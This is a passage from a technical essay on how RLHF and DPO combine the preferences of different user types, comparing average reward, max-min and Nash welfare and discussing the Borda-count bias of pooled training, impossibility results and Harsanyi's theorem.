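The guarantee requires non-negative rewards and no KL penalty, and it becomes weak when there are many types. It also depends on where zero is set on each type's reward scale. If 10 points are added to all of B's rewards, half of B's best reward is 7, which is less than B gets from any response, so the guarantee no longer protects B.

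Mandal and Gan also argue for Nash welfare with four axioms that only this rule satisfies together. Three are Pareto optimality, anonymity and continuity. The fourth makes the ranking of two policies depend only on the ratio of each agent's rewards under them. This axiom is mainly what distinguishes Nash welfare from other rules, and it requires a meaningful zero. Raising a reward from 1 to 2 doubles it, but if 10 is added to every reward, the same change is an increase of only 9%. The axiom therefore can't be applied to rewards learned from comparison data until the developer has chosen a baseline.

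### Little evidence from language models

There is very little evidence on how the product works in large language models. Zhong and colleagues test their Nash algorithm only in a small simulation with 24 parties, three prompts and nine possible responses to each. The algorithm came closer to the best Nash welfare than fitting each party separately or pooling all parties into one reward model, and it also beat the pooled model on the average and the minimum. However, as in the Tulu experiment on max-min, the algorithm and the pooled model differ in both the reward models and the rule. Zhong and colleagues cite earlier work by Bakker and colleagues (2022), who used the power-mean family to fine-tune language models towards consensus.

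In *GTAlign*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a language model on a product of welfare scores, but the two parties are the user and the model itself. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B to maximise √(U · L), where U is the user's welfare score and L is the model's. Compared with their baselines, they report 7.2% higher social welfare and 4.9% better answers on the four kinds of task used in training. The scores have a built-in zero because the developers defined them directly instead of inferring them from comparisons. Both scores depend mostly on answer quality and length, which make up 70% of the user's score and 60% of the model's, so the results provide little evidence about user types that want opposite things.

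*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) uses Nash welfare to evaluate results for groups of 12 and 100 users, but not as the training objective. *APPA* (2026) compares language models trained on the average of group rewards, on the minimum, and with weights that adapt during training. The adaptive weights consistently served the worst-off group better than training on the minimum did. This is mildly encouraging for training on the product, which also shifts weight gradually towards types with low rewards, but the comparison didn't include the product. A direct test would train models on the average, the product and the minimum of the same learned rewards, and report the results for each type.

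### A tiny gain for someone near zero

The best-known objection to the rule comes from the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who argues in *Bentham or Nash?* (1981) that a tiny, perhaps barely perceptible change for someone with very low welfare can outweigh enormous changes for other people.

Suppose there are only two responses. The first gives A a gain of 7 and B a gain of 0.01, and the second gives A 3.5 and B 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A prefers the first response 97% of the time, while B prefers the second only 50.25% of the time. But the product of the two users' gains is the same for both responses, and the best Nash policy is an even mixture of them. Compared with always giving the first response, A loses 1.75 points so that B can gain 0.005. Maximizing the average always selects the first response. Max-min always selects the second, so the objection applies even more strongly to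 max-min.

The 1/n guarantee limits when this can happen. With two types, B gets at least half of the highest reward it could get, so it can end up near zero only if no response would give it much reward. But this doesn't answer Ng's objection, because the rule then lowers A's reward for the sake of a type that can hardly benefit.

Zhu and colleagues defend the product partly because it has diminishing returns, so improvements for the better-off party count for less. This argument is weaker for rewards than for money, where it works well because an extra pound usually matters less to a rich person. Rewards are supposed to measure how much someone values a response, so they should already include any diminishing returns.

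A better reply is that B's gain may not be tiny. B's nearly random choices could mean that B hardly cares, but they could also mean that B's annotators were careless or found the responses hard to judge. In that case B's true stake might be a hundred times larger, and Nash welfare would protect it because the rule doesn't depend on the scale of each user's rewards. We can't distinguish these cases from the comparisons alone. One of Ng's arguments for an unweighted sum, which he traces to the economist Francis Edgeworth, rests on counting each person's smallest perceptible change equally. The Bradley-Terry model relies on a similar assumption, that equally consistent choices reflect equal differences in reward. Ng's objection deserves serious attention from anyone who accepts that assumption, but rejecting it is a reason to prefer the product to the average.

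The objection also depends on what zero means. If zero is a state of misery, a person just above it may have a strong claim to help. But a type that gains only 0.01 over an empty reply gets little out of the model and isn't miserable. If the developer sets zero at a worse outcome, so that both types' gains rise by 5 points, Nash welfare always selects the first response.

Even with an agreed origin, the rule needs more precision than the data can provide. A gain of 0.01 means that B prefers a response to the baseline 50.25% of the time, and a gain of 0.02 means 50.5%. After 40,000 comparisons, the standard error is still as large as this difference, so B's effective weight could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The developer can set a floor of, say, 0.5 on the gains used to compute the weights. When A's gain is 7, a one-point gain for B would then justify a loss of at most 14 points for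 A, instead of 700. But the floor is measured in points, so the rule is no longer independent of scale for types whose gains fall below it.

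## Estimating the average reward from preference data

The average passes the test that rules out max-min and Nash welfare on raw rewards, but standard preference training doesn't maximise it. If a developer pools everyone's comparisons and fits one reward model, that model generally ranks the responses differently than their average reward would.

The cause is the curve in the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose Δ_u is the amount by which type u prefers one response to another. The share of all choices that go to the first response is the average of σ(Δ_u) over users, but a single reward model treats this share as σ of a single difference. If that difference is to be the average one, this has to hold:

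average of σ(Δ_u) = σ(average of Δ_u)

When types disagree, a response's win rate usually differs from the one its average reward implies, because σ flattens out at large reward differences. A type that prefers a response by 3 points already chooses it 95% of the time, so a preference of 10 points can add at most another 5 percentage points. In the running example, A prefers y1 to y2 by 3 points and B prefers y2 by 2, so y1 is better by 0.5 points on average. If everyone preferred y1 by 0.5 points, it would win 62% of comparisons, but it actually wins 54%.

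### Why pooled training follows the Borda count

Pooled training ranks responses by their Borda count, which is how often each one beats a random alternative. Shirali and colleagues adapt this result from Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023).

Let D(y) be the share of y among the responses that annotators compare, p(y, y') the share of choices that go to y over y', and s(y) the score that training gives to y. For a reward model, s(y) is the fitted reward. For DPO it is β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). With unlimited data, both methods minimise

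−Σ_{y, y'} D(y) · D(y') · p(y, y') · log σ(s(y) − s(y'))

Setting the derivative with respect to s(y) to zero gives

Σ_{y'} D(y') · σ(s(y) − s(y')) = Σ_{y'} D(y') · p(y, y')

The right side is the Borda count of y. The left side is an increasing function of s(y), and it is the same function for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count has a higher score. With only one type of user, the scores rank the responses in the same order as the rewards, and pooling does no harm.

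In the running example, if annotators compare the three responses equally often, the results are as follows.

| Response | Average reward | Wins against y1 | Wins against y2 | Wins against y3 | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 5.5 | – | 53.6% | 52.2% | 51.9% |
| y2 | 5 | 46.4% | – | 61.1% | 52.5% |
| y3 | 4 | 47.8% | 38.9% | – | 45.6% |

(The Borda count includes the chance of drawing the same response twice, which counts as a 50% win.)

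y1 has the highest average and beats both of the others, but y2 has the highest Borda count because it beats y3 more clearly. Pooling also shrinks the gaps between scores, since disagreement between users looks like indifference. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, DPO gives y2 a probability of 54% and y1 43%, whereas maximising the average would give y1 more than 99%.

Shirali and colleagues illustrate the problem with summaries of different lengths, for three equally large types.

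| Summary | Reward to A | Reward to B | Reward to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The short and long summaries tie for the highest average reward. A and C each choose the medium summary over the short one 73% of the time, and B does so 5% of the time, for an average of 50.3%. When the alternative is the long summary, A's and B's rates are swapped, so the average is again 50.3%. The medium summary therefore has the highest Borda count, although it has the lowest average reward.

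The margin is very small here. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, DPO gives the medium summary a probability of 33.6%, compared with 26.4% under the average reward. But if all rewards were twice as large, the medium summary would win 59% of its comparisons, and its shortfall in average reward would also double. Pooled training would therefore favour it more strongly even though choosing it would lose more average reward.

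Pooling can also hide a serious loss to a minority. In another of their examples, 90% of users prefer y2 to y1 by half a point, and the other 10% find y2 offensive and prefer y1 by 10.5 points. y1 has the higher average reward, but y2 wins 56% of comparisons.

### The choice of comparisons changes the ranking

A response's Borda count, unlike its average reward, depends on how often annotators see it with each alternative. In the running example, y2 has the highest Borda count only if y3 makes up more than 29% of the responses in the comparisons; below that share, y1 does. A developer could therefore change the model's preferred answer by generating more copies of y3, even though neither method ranks y3 first. Collecting more data wouldn't fix this, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

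Shirali and colleagues tested how common this is with 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They grouped respondents by political leaning and estimated each group's reward for each answer from the share of the group that chose it. They then calculated the Borda ranking with all answers sampled equally and looked for another sampling distribution that would change it. The ranking could change for 306 questions (20%), and the top answer could change for 136 of these. For half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability between answers was enough to change the ranking.

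One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, though each political group ranked it second or third. The average ranked "not at all likely" first.

These figures show that sampling can matter with realistic patterns of disagreement. They don't show how often it changes a trained model, because the survey respondents didn't compare pairs of model responses and the test searched for a harmful sampling distribution. Shirali and colleagues say that the Borda and average rankings agreed on most questions, perhaps because the groups often gave similar answers.

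### Why anonymous comparisons can't reveal the average

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward if the comparisons are anonymous, meaning that they don't record who made them or which ones came from the same person. Their simplest proof has four steps.

1. Take any population with average rewards r̄ and no ties. Multiply everyone's rewards by a large number γ, reduce these users to a share 1/γ of the population, and fill the remaining places with users who are indifferent between all responses. The average is still (1/γ) · γ · r̄ = r̄.

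2. Indifferent users choose at random, so every response now wins between 50% − 50%/γ and 50% + 50%/γ of its comparisons. For any fixed number of comparisons, a large enough γ makes the data almost impossible to tell from coin tosses.

3. Suppose a method finds the correct ranking of m responses with a probability of at least 1/m! + ε, where 1/m! is the probability of guessing it. Since the method can't tell the data from coin tosses, it must also return that ranking with almost the same probability when the data really are coin tosses.

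4. The same argument applies to each of the m! possible rankings. On coin tosses, their probabilities would add up to about 1 + m! · ε. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so ε must be zero.

For example, if everyone prefers y1 to y2 by 1 point, y1 wins 73% of comparisons. If 1% of users prefer y1 by 100 points and the rest are indifferent, the average difference is still 1 point, but y1 wins only 50.5%.

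The proof assumes that the number of comparisons a method needs may depend only on the average rewards, and it uses extremely strong preferences. A simpler example needs neither this assumption nor such strong preferences. Suppose two thirds of users choose y1 over y2 70% of the time, and the other third choose y1 10% of the time. Then y1 wins exactly half of all comparisons. The first group prefers y1 by 0.85 points and the second prefers y2 by 2.20, so y2 is better by 0.17 points on average. If we swap the two responses, we get a second population in which y1 is better by 0.17 points on average but still wins exactly half of all comparisons. We can't tell these populations apart even with infinitely many anonymous comparisons.

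This weakens the case for the average as the rule whose ranking the data can determine. Proposition 3.1 assumes that the developer knows each type's choice probabilities. Anonymous data don't determine the ranking under the average or max-min, because populations that fit the data equally well have different rankings. Better comparison data can solve this problem for the average, but no comparison data can determine the offsets that max-min and Nash welfare on raw rewards depend on.

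### How much average reward anonymous data can cost

Even if a method can't find the best policy, it may get fairly close. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how close with a method's distortion, which is the highest possible average reward divided by the average reward of the method's policy, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that the average reward might be only half of what was possible. Unlike the ranking of policies by average reward, this ratio depends on where zero lies, so they assume that all rewards lie between zero and a common maximum, here called G.

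If each user supplies one comparison, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(G/2) · (1 + e^(−G)) / (1 − e^(−G))

This is about 1.1 for G = 1, 2.5 for G = 5 and 5 for G = 10. In the proof, a small minority of users values one of many responses at G and all the others at zero. The majority values that response at zero and all the others at a tiny positive amount. The groups are sized so that every response wins half of its comparisons. When G is 10, the response the minority favors has five times the average reward of any other, but nothing in the data distinguishes it.

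One method achieves this bound exactly. Nash learning from human feedback takes its name from the Nash equilibrium in game theory and has nothing to do with Nash welfare. It looks for a policy whose responses win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other policy that stays equally close to the reference policy. The guarantee follows from drawing a straight line above the curve σ. For any policies π and π', the line shows that

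(share of comparisons that π wins against π') − ½ ≤ r̄(π)/4 − c · r̄(π'), where c = (σ(G) − ½)/G

Here r̄ is a policy's average reward. If π' has the highest average reward of any policy, the left side can't be negative, so r̄(π') is at most r̄(π)/(4c), which is the bound above.

RLHF and DPO have weaker guarantees. Without a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference policy, their distortion grows no faster than G², but for large G it is at least about G, which is twice the best possible. With such a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in G. This happens when annotators mostly see a response that the reference policy hardly ever gives. The reward model then fits comparisons with that response well but misorders the other responses, which are the ones the policy has to choose among. If the sampling also favours particular pairs of responses, the distortion can be unbounded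 even for a fixed G.

These are worst cases. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when annotators compare responses drawn from the reference policy. In the running example, Nash learning without a KL penalty picks y1, which has the highest average reward. In the summary example, it picks the medium summary, as DPO does, and loses a quarter of the possible average reward.

### Following the majority on each pair

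A developer with only anonymous data can also make an assumption about how users differ. *The Sign Estimator* assumes that their rewards are symmetric around the average, so for every user whose rewards depart from the average in one direction, another user's depart equally in the opposite direction. If two responses have the same average reward, these deviations cancel and each response wins half the comparisons. Raising one response's average makes it win more often, so the response that wins the majority of comparisons has the higher average reward.

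(The paper states the assumption for the rewards of each response separately, but its proof needs the differences between responses to be symmetric, which is a stronger condition.)

The sign estimator changes only the loss function. Ordinary training uses the size of a majority, whereas the sign estimator fits the reward function whose ranking agrees with as many individual choices as possible. The number of agreements has no useful gradient, so the implementation replaces it with a smooth approximation that gets steeper during training.

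Two equally large types are always symmetric, since their average lies halfway between them. The sign estimator therefore ranks y1 first in the running example, which DPO gets wrong. But in the summary example, two types slightly prefer the medium summary to the short one, and the third strongly prefers the short one. The deviations aren't symmetric, and the sign estimator also picks the medium summary.

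The same difficulty arises in the paper's own example against standard training, where 70% of users prefer an option by 1 point and 30% oppose it by 3 points or more. Standard training picks the option although its average is negative. The sign estimator would too, because the option wins more than 51% of comparisons. Assuming symmetry therefore rules out the case that worries people most, in which a small group has much more at stake than everyone else.

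The sign estimator did well in tests where the symmetry was not exact. The tests used 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers and 200 simulated people, each a language model prompted with a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. With 200,000 comparisons, standard training disagreed with the true average about 13% of the time and the sign estimator less than 8%. The grouping method from MaxMin-RLHF did better than standard training with two groups but worse with three or five. It never beat the sign estimator, even though it used information about which comparisons came from the same person. However, the differences between the simulated people were fairly mild, with an average disagreement between two of them of only about 10 percentage points.

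In theory, the sign estimator's error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as much data. This assumes that each reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response. Under this assumption, the estimator recovers the average weights except for their overall scale, which the developer can absorb into β.

With such rewards, comparing very similar responses also avoids the impossibility result. σ is almost a straight line over the small reward differences between them, so the share of choices each response wins directly reflects the average difference. But these choices are nearly random. If the differences in the 50% example were ten times smaller, y2 would win 50.4% of choices, and it would take over 10,000 comparisons just for the margin over 50% to equal its standard error.

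### Two choices from the same person

Knowing which comparisons came from the same person reveals how much people disagree. Shirali and colleagues use this to correct DPO. If Δ̄ is the average difference in reward and V is its variance across users, then approximately

average of σ(Δ_u) ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½ · σ''(Δ̄) · V

DPO uses only the first term on the right. The second accounts for the curve of σ. To estimate V, the developer trains a second model to predict the probability that one person makes two given choices. For a single pair of responses, let J1 be the probability that a random person would pick the first response twice, and J2 the probability of picking it once and then switching. J1 + J2 is the ordinary probability of picking it, and J1 is the average of the squared probabilities. The variance estimate is therefore

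V = (J1 − (J1 + J2)²) / σ'(Δ̄)²

In the running example, J1 is 46.1% and J2 is 7.5% for y1 against y2. This gives an estimated variance of V = 3.1 and lowers the predicted share of choices from 62% to 53.2%, close to the true 53.6%. The agreement is partly luck, because the true variance is 6.25 and the errors of the two approximations nearly cancel.

The method needs two comparisons by the same person, but these can be on any prompts, so nobody has to label the same pair twice. The second model extrapolates from these comparisons to estimate V, and the estimate is only as accurate as the extrapolation.

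Knowing J1 and J2 exactly doesn't always determine the ranking. In both populations where y1 and y2 each win half the comparisons, a random person picks y1 twice 33% of the time, so the correction can't distinguish the two populations. A third choice by the same person would distinguish them, since the probability of picking y1 three times is 22.9% in one population and 26.1% in the other. But three choices per person still wouldn't distinguish some other populations.

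Shirali and colleagues tested the correction in a small simulation with three user types, 40 prompts and 40 responses. DPO favoured compromise responses with a lower average reward, while the corrected version moved towards the responses with the highest average reward. It came closest when they made the correction stronger than the theoretically recommended level.

Disagreement can also have other causes. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether it reflects lasting differences between people or ties that annotators would report if they didn't have to pick a winner. Repeated labels also help distinguish these cases, because people with lasting preferences tend to repeat their choices.

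### One choice from every type

If one person of each type labels every pair, the developer can recover the average exactly by using only unanimous votes. Let there be n equally large types. Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(Δ)/σ(−Δ) = e^Δ. The probability that everyone picks the first response, divided by the probability that everyone picks the second, is therefore the product of e^(Δ_u) over all types, or e raised to the sum of their differences. Among unanimous votes, the share for the first response is thus

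σ(Δ_1 + … + Δ_n) = σ(n · Δ̄)

The developer can run ordinary DPO on these votes, with the difference in scores multiplied by n. In the running example, A and B both pick y1 over y2 11.4% of the time and both pick y2 4.2% of the time, so y1 wins 73% of the unanimous votes. This corresponds to a total difference of 1 point, which gives the correct average difference of 0.5.

However, 84% of the votes are split and go unused. With ten types that are all nearly indifferent, 99.8% would be split.

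Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no loss function that trains the policy directly can both learn from split votes and always find the best policy for the average. For the correct policy to minimise the loss, the loss's expected slope must be zero there, whatever the types' choice probabilities are. Suppose all types but one are almost certain how they will vote, and those votes are split. Essentially only two outcomes are then possible, and their slopes must cancel, which fixes one in terms of the other. With four or more types, two can be uncertain while the others still disagree. There are then essentially four possible outcomes, and their slopes can cancel for every combination of probabilities only if all four are zero. The loss from a split vote therefore can't depend on the policy, so split votes can't help train it.

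The theorem covers only losses that depend on the prompt and responses only through the probabilities of the trained and reference policies. It doesn't rule out using split votes to fit reward models.

### The test on Llama-3-8B

Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimity method on Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, using 160,800 pairs of chatbot responses for training and 17,104 for testing. They replaced the original labels with labels from three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length responses. The table shows how often each trained model ranked a test pair in the same order as the true average reward, averaged over five training runs.

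| What they trained | Pooled labels | Unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| Policy, trained directly | 67.4% | 71.7% |

The method helped in all five runs, though the gain for policies ranged from 1 to 9 percentage points. The choice between a reward model and a policy mattered much more than the choice of labels. Even with pooled labels, a reward model matched the average far more often than a policy trained directly on unanimous labels.

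The comparison also gives the unanimity method an advantage. The simulated types voted on each pair repeatedly until they agreed, so no pair was discarded and each needed at least three labels, while the pooled method got one label per pair. Some of the improvement may come from these extra labels, which also make the final label less noisy. Real annotators with firm and opposite views might never agree, however often they were asked.

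The experiment counts agreement with the average as success, so it shows that the method comes closer to the average but doesn't test whether users are better off with that target than with another. Length alone determined the rewards, which gave the models a much easier pattern to learn than real differences in taste or values.

### Separate reward models, and how to find the types

The most practical way to get the average seems to be to fit a reward model for each type of user, rather than train the policy directly from the votes. The developer averages the models' scores, uses the averages to relabel the comparisons, and runs any standard method on the result. This uses split votes as well as unanimous ones, but it requires training and storing several reward models. The averages also use each type's differences in reward without adjusting for their scale.

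The developer also has to know who belongs to which type. Without a questionnaire, it has to infer the types from the annotators' choices, and whether it can do so depends on the form of the question. In the 2026 version of their work on min-max regret, Chidambaram and colleagues show that pairwise comparisons can't identify users' hidden preferences if each user supplies only limited data, even with infinitely many users. Rankings of three or more responses can identify them, even if the rankings are incomplete.

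Asking people to rank three responses can distinguish populations that pairwise comparisons can't. Suppose half of one population ranks summaries as long, medium, short, and the other half as short, medium, long. In a second population, half rank them as medium, long, short, and the other half as short, long, medium. In both populations, every summary wins half of its comparisons against each of the others, but the medium summary always comes second in the first population and never does in the second. MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people’s preferences* reports a related proof by researchers at MIT that two-way comparisons alone reveal nothing about how preferences for different options are correlated, while rankings of three do.

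Rankings of a single set of three responses still can't identify every population, because there are only six possible orders and many different mixtures of types can produce them with the same frequencies. The developer needs rankings of many different responses and a model that links a type's rewards across them. But asking annotators to rank three responses instead of two is a modest change, and unlike collecting a vote from every type, it doesn't require knowing the types in advance.

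### The data that max-min and Nash welfare need

Max-min and Nash welfare depend on each type's gain over a baseline, not just the average gain, and each type's gain can't be determined from anonymous comparisons. If a response wins half of its comparisons against the baseline, all users may be indifferent, or half may gain 5 points while the other half lose 5. The smallest gain is 0 in the first case and −5 in the second.

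Most of the methods for estimating the average don't help either. The sign estimator, the variance correction and the unanimity method each produce a single score per response, which doesn't show which type gains or loses. The votes collected for the unanimity method would be enough if the developer used them to fit a reward model for each type, and so would rankings that identify the types.

A developer with a separate reward model for each type of user needs only each type's share of the population to estimate the average reward, but needs comparisons with the baseline to estimate max-min or Nash welfare.

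## Setting the weights, and who gains or loses by them

A developer with a reward model for each type of user still has to decide how much weight to give each type. Proposition 3.1 leads to a weighted sum of rewards but does not specify the weights. Harsanyi's theorem gives the same kind of sum from assumptions about risk rather than about data, and the arguments over it are largely about what its weights mean.

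### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered an impartial observer who must rank risky outcomes for a whole society. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, states the result without the symmetry assumption used in the earlier case for the average. It needs only the other three assumptions: each person ranks gambles by expected utility, the observer does too, and the observer is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone else is (*Pareto indifference*).

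It follows that u = Σ_i a_i · u_i + b, where u is the observer's utility, u_i is person i's utility, and the weights a_i and the constant b are fixed.

By Pareto indifference, if each person gets the same expected utility from two gambles, the observer values the gambles equally. The observer's value is therefore some function W of people's expected utilities. A policy is a gamble over responses. In the running example, y1 is worth 10 to type A and 1 to type B, and y3 is worth 4 to each, so an even mixture of the two gives expected rewards of (7, 2.5). Since the observer also follows expected utility theory, W(7, 2.5) must be halfway between W(10, 1) and W(4, 4). A function that meets this condition for every mixture is a weighted sum plus a constant.

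A developer who accepted the three assumptions of Harsanyi's theorem would have to use a weighted sum even if they knew every type's true level of reward. Proposition 3.1 and the theorem of d'Aspremont and Gevers, by contrast, depend on the developer not knowing these levels.

The two approaches are closely related, though. Suppose the observer compares two policies, then mixes each half and half with the same third policy. Mixing halves every type's gains and adds a separate constant to each type's expected reward. Expected utility theory requires the ranking to stay the same, and so does offset invariance. Mongin proves that, once only people's utilities matter, this part of expected utility theory is equivalent to comparing gains but not levels. He suggests that the theorem is most useful as a challenge to people who accept its assumptions but still want to apply Rawls's rule.

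Like Proposition 3.1, the three assumptions allow zero, negative and unequal weights.

### Objections from Sen and Diamond

Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's weights aren't fixed in advance. The theorem shows that some weights exist for a given set of utility functions. The weights might be different for another set, whereas utilitarians want everybody to have a weight of 1 whatever they prefer.

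Mongin answers this by requiring a single rule for every possible set of expected utility functions. If the rule ranks two gambles using only people's utilities from those two gambles, it must use the same weights for every set. If the rule also satisfies anonymity, the weights must be equal.

Sen's other objection, which is harder to meet, is that expected utility theory assigns numbers to outcomes to predict which gambles a person will choose, and these numbers needn't measure how much better off the person is. If each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, for example, maximising the sum of utilities gives priority to people with low well-being. Harsanyi thought that utilities inferred from gambles do measure how important outcomes are to a person. Mongin reports that most decision theorists disagree, and concludes that only a further ethical claim could link these utilities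 to well-being.

Preference training adds to this problem because annotators compare single responses, not gambles. Training infers their rewards from how consistently they prefer one response to another. B's rewards of 1, 3 and 4 imply that B would rather have y2 for certain than an even chance of y1 or y3, which has an average reward of 2.5, but no comparison of single responses tests this. Harsanyi's theorem therefore supports averaging learned rewards only if those rewards also describe people's attitudes to risk.

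In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, the economist Peter Diamond (1967) attacked a different assumption, that the observer follows expected utility theory. He considered a benefit that only one of two people can have. If it's equally good for either to get it, an observer who follows the theory must be indifferent between giving it to one of them and tossing a coin. But the coin toss seems fairer, because it gives both a chance.

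Harsanyi replied in a 1975 paper, *Nonlinear Social Welfare Functions: Do Welfare Economists Have a Special Exemption from Bayesian Rationality?* Another reply is that if people care about having had a fair chance, their own utilities should include this, and the coin toss then scores higher without any change to the theorem. Epstein and Segal, in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (1992), instead change the assumption about the observer and derive a variant of the theorem that allows for a concern with fair chances. For example, the product of two people's expected utilities is a quadratic function that favours the coin toss.

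Diamond's objection has less force for a model that answers many questions. With a KL penalty, two responses with the same average reward get the same probability if the reference policy treats them equally, so each type sometimes gets the response it prefers. But if the averages differ even slightly, this can change. If one response is worth (10, 0) and the other (0, 11), the average rewards are 5 and 5.5, and with β = 0.1 the second response gets more than 99% of the probability. A developer who thinks A should get its preferred response more often has to reject the average, or argue that A's rewards leave something out.

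### What it takes to change the choice

Let w be B's weight and 1 − w be A's. The scores are then 10 − 9w for y1, 7 − 4w for y2 and 4 for y3. The table also shows how much each B user must count relative to each A user for B's weight to be w.

| Weight on B | Winner | Relative weight per B user, if B is 50% of users | Relative weight per B user, if B is 10% of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | y1 | Below 1.5 | Below 13.5 |
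| 0.6 to 0.75 | y2 | 1.5 to 3 | 13.5 to 27 |
| Above 0.75 | y3 | Above 3 | Above 27 |

The ratios in the last column are high because there are nine A users for every B user. Moving from y1 to y2 takes 27 points in total from the nine A users and gives the B user 2, so the B user's points must count 13.5 times as much. Moving from y2 to y3 takes another 27 points from the A users and gives the B user only 1.

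If each type gets the same weight regardless of size, and B is 10% of the population, each B user counts nine times as much as an A user. This is still not enough to move the choice from y1. In other cases, equal weight per type favors the smaller group far too much. Suppose 99% of users prefer one response by 1 point and 1% prefer another by 2 points. Equal weight per type picks the second response, so in every hundred users, 99 lose 1 point each and one gains 2.

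Some responses never score highest, whatever the weights. If y2 were worth (6, 2.8) instead of (7, 3), y1 or y3 would always score higher, although neither is better than y2 for both types. A mixture of one third y1 and two thirds y3 gives expected rewards of (6, 3), so never using y2 loses little on average. But a B user who asks only one question has a one in three chance of getting y1, which is worth 1 to them.

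Shirali and colleagues say that unequal weights need a strong justification and are rare in practice, but they accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight to address inequality. They also call the choice of aggregation a social and policy question. These positions are compatible if disadvantage is one of the strong justifications. The evidence of disadvantage has to come from outside the comparisons, such as data on who lacks access to a doctor or a lawyer. A developer can then favour that group without using max-min or assuming that the group's learned rewards are on the same level as everyone else's. The drawback is that a fixed weight doesn't shrink as the group catches up.

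The claim that unequal weights are rare seems doubtful. Developers rarely choose unequal weights openly, but they end up with them whenever the mix of types among annotators differs from the mix among users. If type B makes up 10% of users but 2% of annotators, and the developer weights each type by its share of annotators, each B user counts less than a fifth as much as each A user.

### When the average protects a minority

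It's easy to assume that the average always favours the majority, but it doesn't in the earlier example from Shirali and colleagues, in which 10% of users find y2 offensive:

| Response | Reward to A (90%) | Reward to B (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| y2 | 1 | −10 | −0.1 |

The average picks y1 because each B user loses 21 times as much from y2 as each A user gains, and there are only nine A users per B user. A majority vote would pick y2. The strongest practical argument for the average over vote counting is that a small group can win when it has much more at stake.

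The protection disappears if B's share falls below 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. With the mismatch between users and annotators described above, B's weight would be 2%, so maximizing the average would select the offensive response.

It also depends on measuring B's strong dislike correctly. At a 10% share, B has to prefer y1 by more than 4.5 points for y1 to have the higher average. B chooses y1 98.2% of the time if the gap is 4 points and 99.3% if it is 5. Accidental labels can easily hide this difference. If 4% of everyone's labels were coin tosses, B would appear to prefer y1 by only 3.9 points, and y2 would have the higher estimated average. The developer can model such errors, but only by assuming how common they are.

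### Scale as a hidden weight

Doubling B's rewards, as noted earlier, moves the highest average from y1 to y2:

| Response | Reward to A | Doubled reward to B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| y2 | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| y3 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

If the two types are equally large, multiplying B's rewards by λ has the same effect on the ranking as giving B a weight of λ/(1 + λ). Doubling B's rewards therefore gives B a weight of two thirds, which is in the range where y2 wins. It also makes the combined reward 1.5 times the average with those weights, so when there is a KL penalty, doubling has the further effect of dividing β by 1.5.

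The Bradley-Terry model settles the scale only by assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy. Let v(x, y; u) be how much type u really values a response, and let τ_u measure the noise in that type's choices. A more general model is

Pr(y2 preferred to y1) = σ((v(x, y2; u) − v(x, y1; u)) / τ_u)

The comparisons determine only the ratio v/τ_u, and this ratio is what the developer fits as the reward. Averaging the fitted rewards therefore gives

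Σ_u w_u · r(x, y; u) = Σ_u (w_u / τ_u) · v(x, y; u)

A type whose annotators are twice as noisy counts half as much. Annotators might be noisy because they're in a hurry, reading in a second language, or judging responses on a topic they find hard. None of these is a reason to give the users they represent less weight. Asking them to label the same pair again doesn't help, since doubling both v and τ_u leaves every choice probability the same.

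A change in noise that affects all types equally doesn't harm the average, since it only changes the effective strength of the KL penalty. The same change can harm pooled training, as in another example from Shirali and colleagues, where doubling everyone's noise reverses DPO's ranking of two responses.

In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng also uses Edgeworth's smallest perceptible change to defend comparing utility between people. That supports the Bradley-Terry unit only if annotators are careful, since inconsistent labels can come from carelessness as well as from differences too small to perceive.

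### Without any comparison, Arrow's problem returns

If the noise levels are unknown, the average also fails the test that ruled out max-min and Nash welfare on raw rewards. B's original and doubled rewards both fit the comparisons if the noise can differ, but averaging leads to a different response in each case. Among weighted sums with no negative weights, only those that put all the weight on one type always rank responses the same way whatever the noise levels.

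This is an instance of a result that Sen published in 1970. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, explain it as an extension of Arrow's theorem. Arrow assumed that a planner knows only how each person ranks the outcomes. Sen showed that the theorem still holds if the planner also knows how each person's gains compare with that person's other gains, but not how they compare with anyone else's.

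To see why, take B's rewards from y1 and y2, which are 1 and 3. Multiplying them by 499.5 and subtracting 498.5 gives 1 and 1,000, which preserves only B's ranking of the two outcomes. In general, a planner who must allow any change of scale and offset for each person must also allow, for any two outcomes, every change that preserves that person's ranking. Arrow's independence axiom lets the planner look at only two outcomes at a time, so the planner can't use the sizes of the gains. If the planner's ranking must also be continuous and favour an outcome that's better for everyone, one person's preferences determine it. If it must be anonymous as well, no ranking meets all the conditions.

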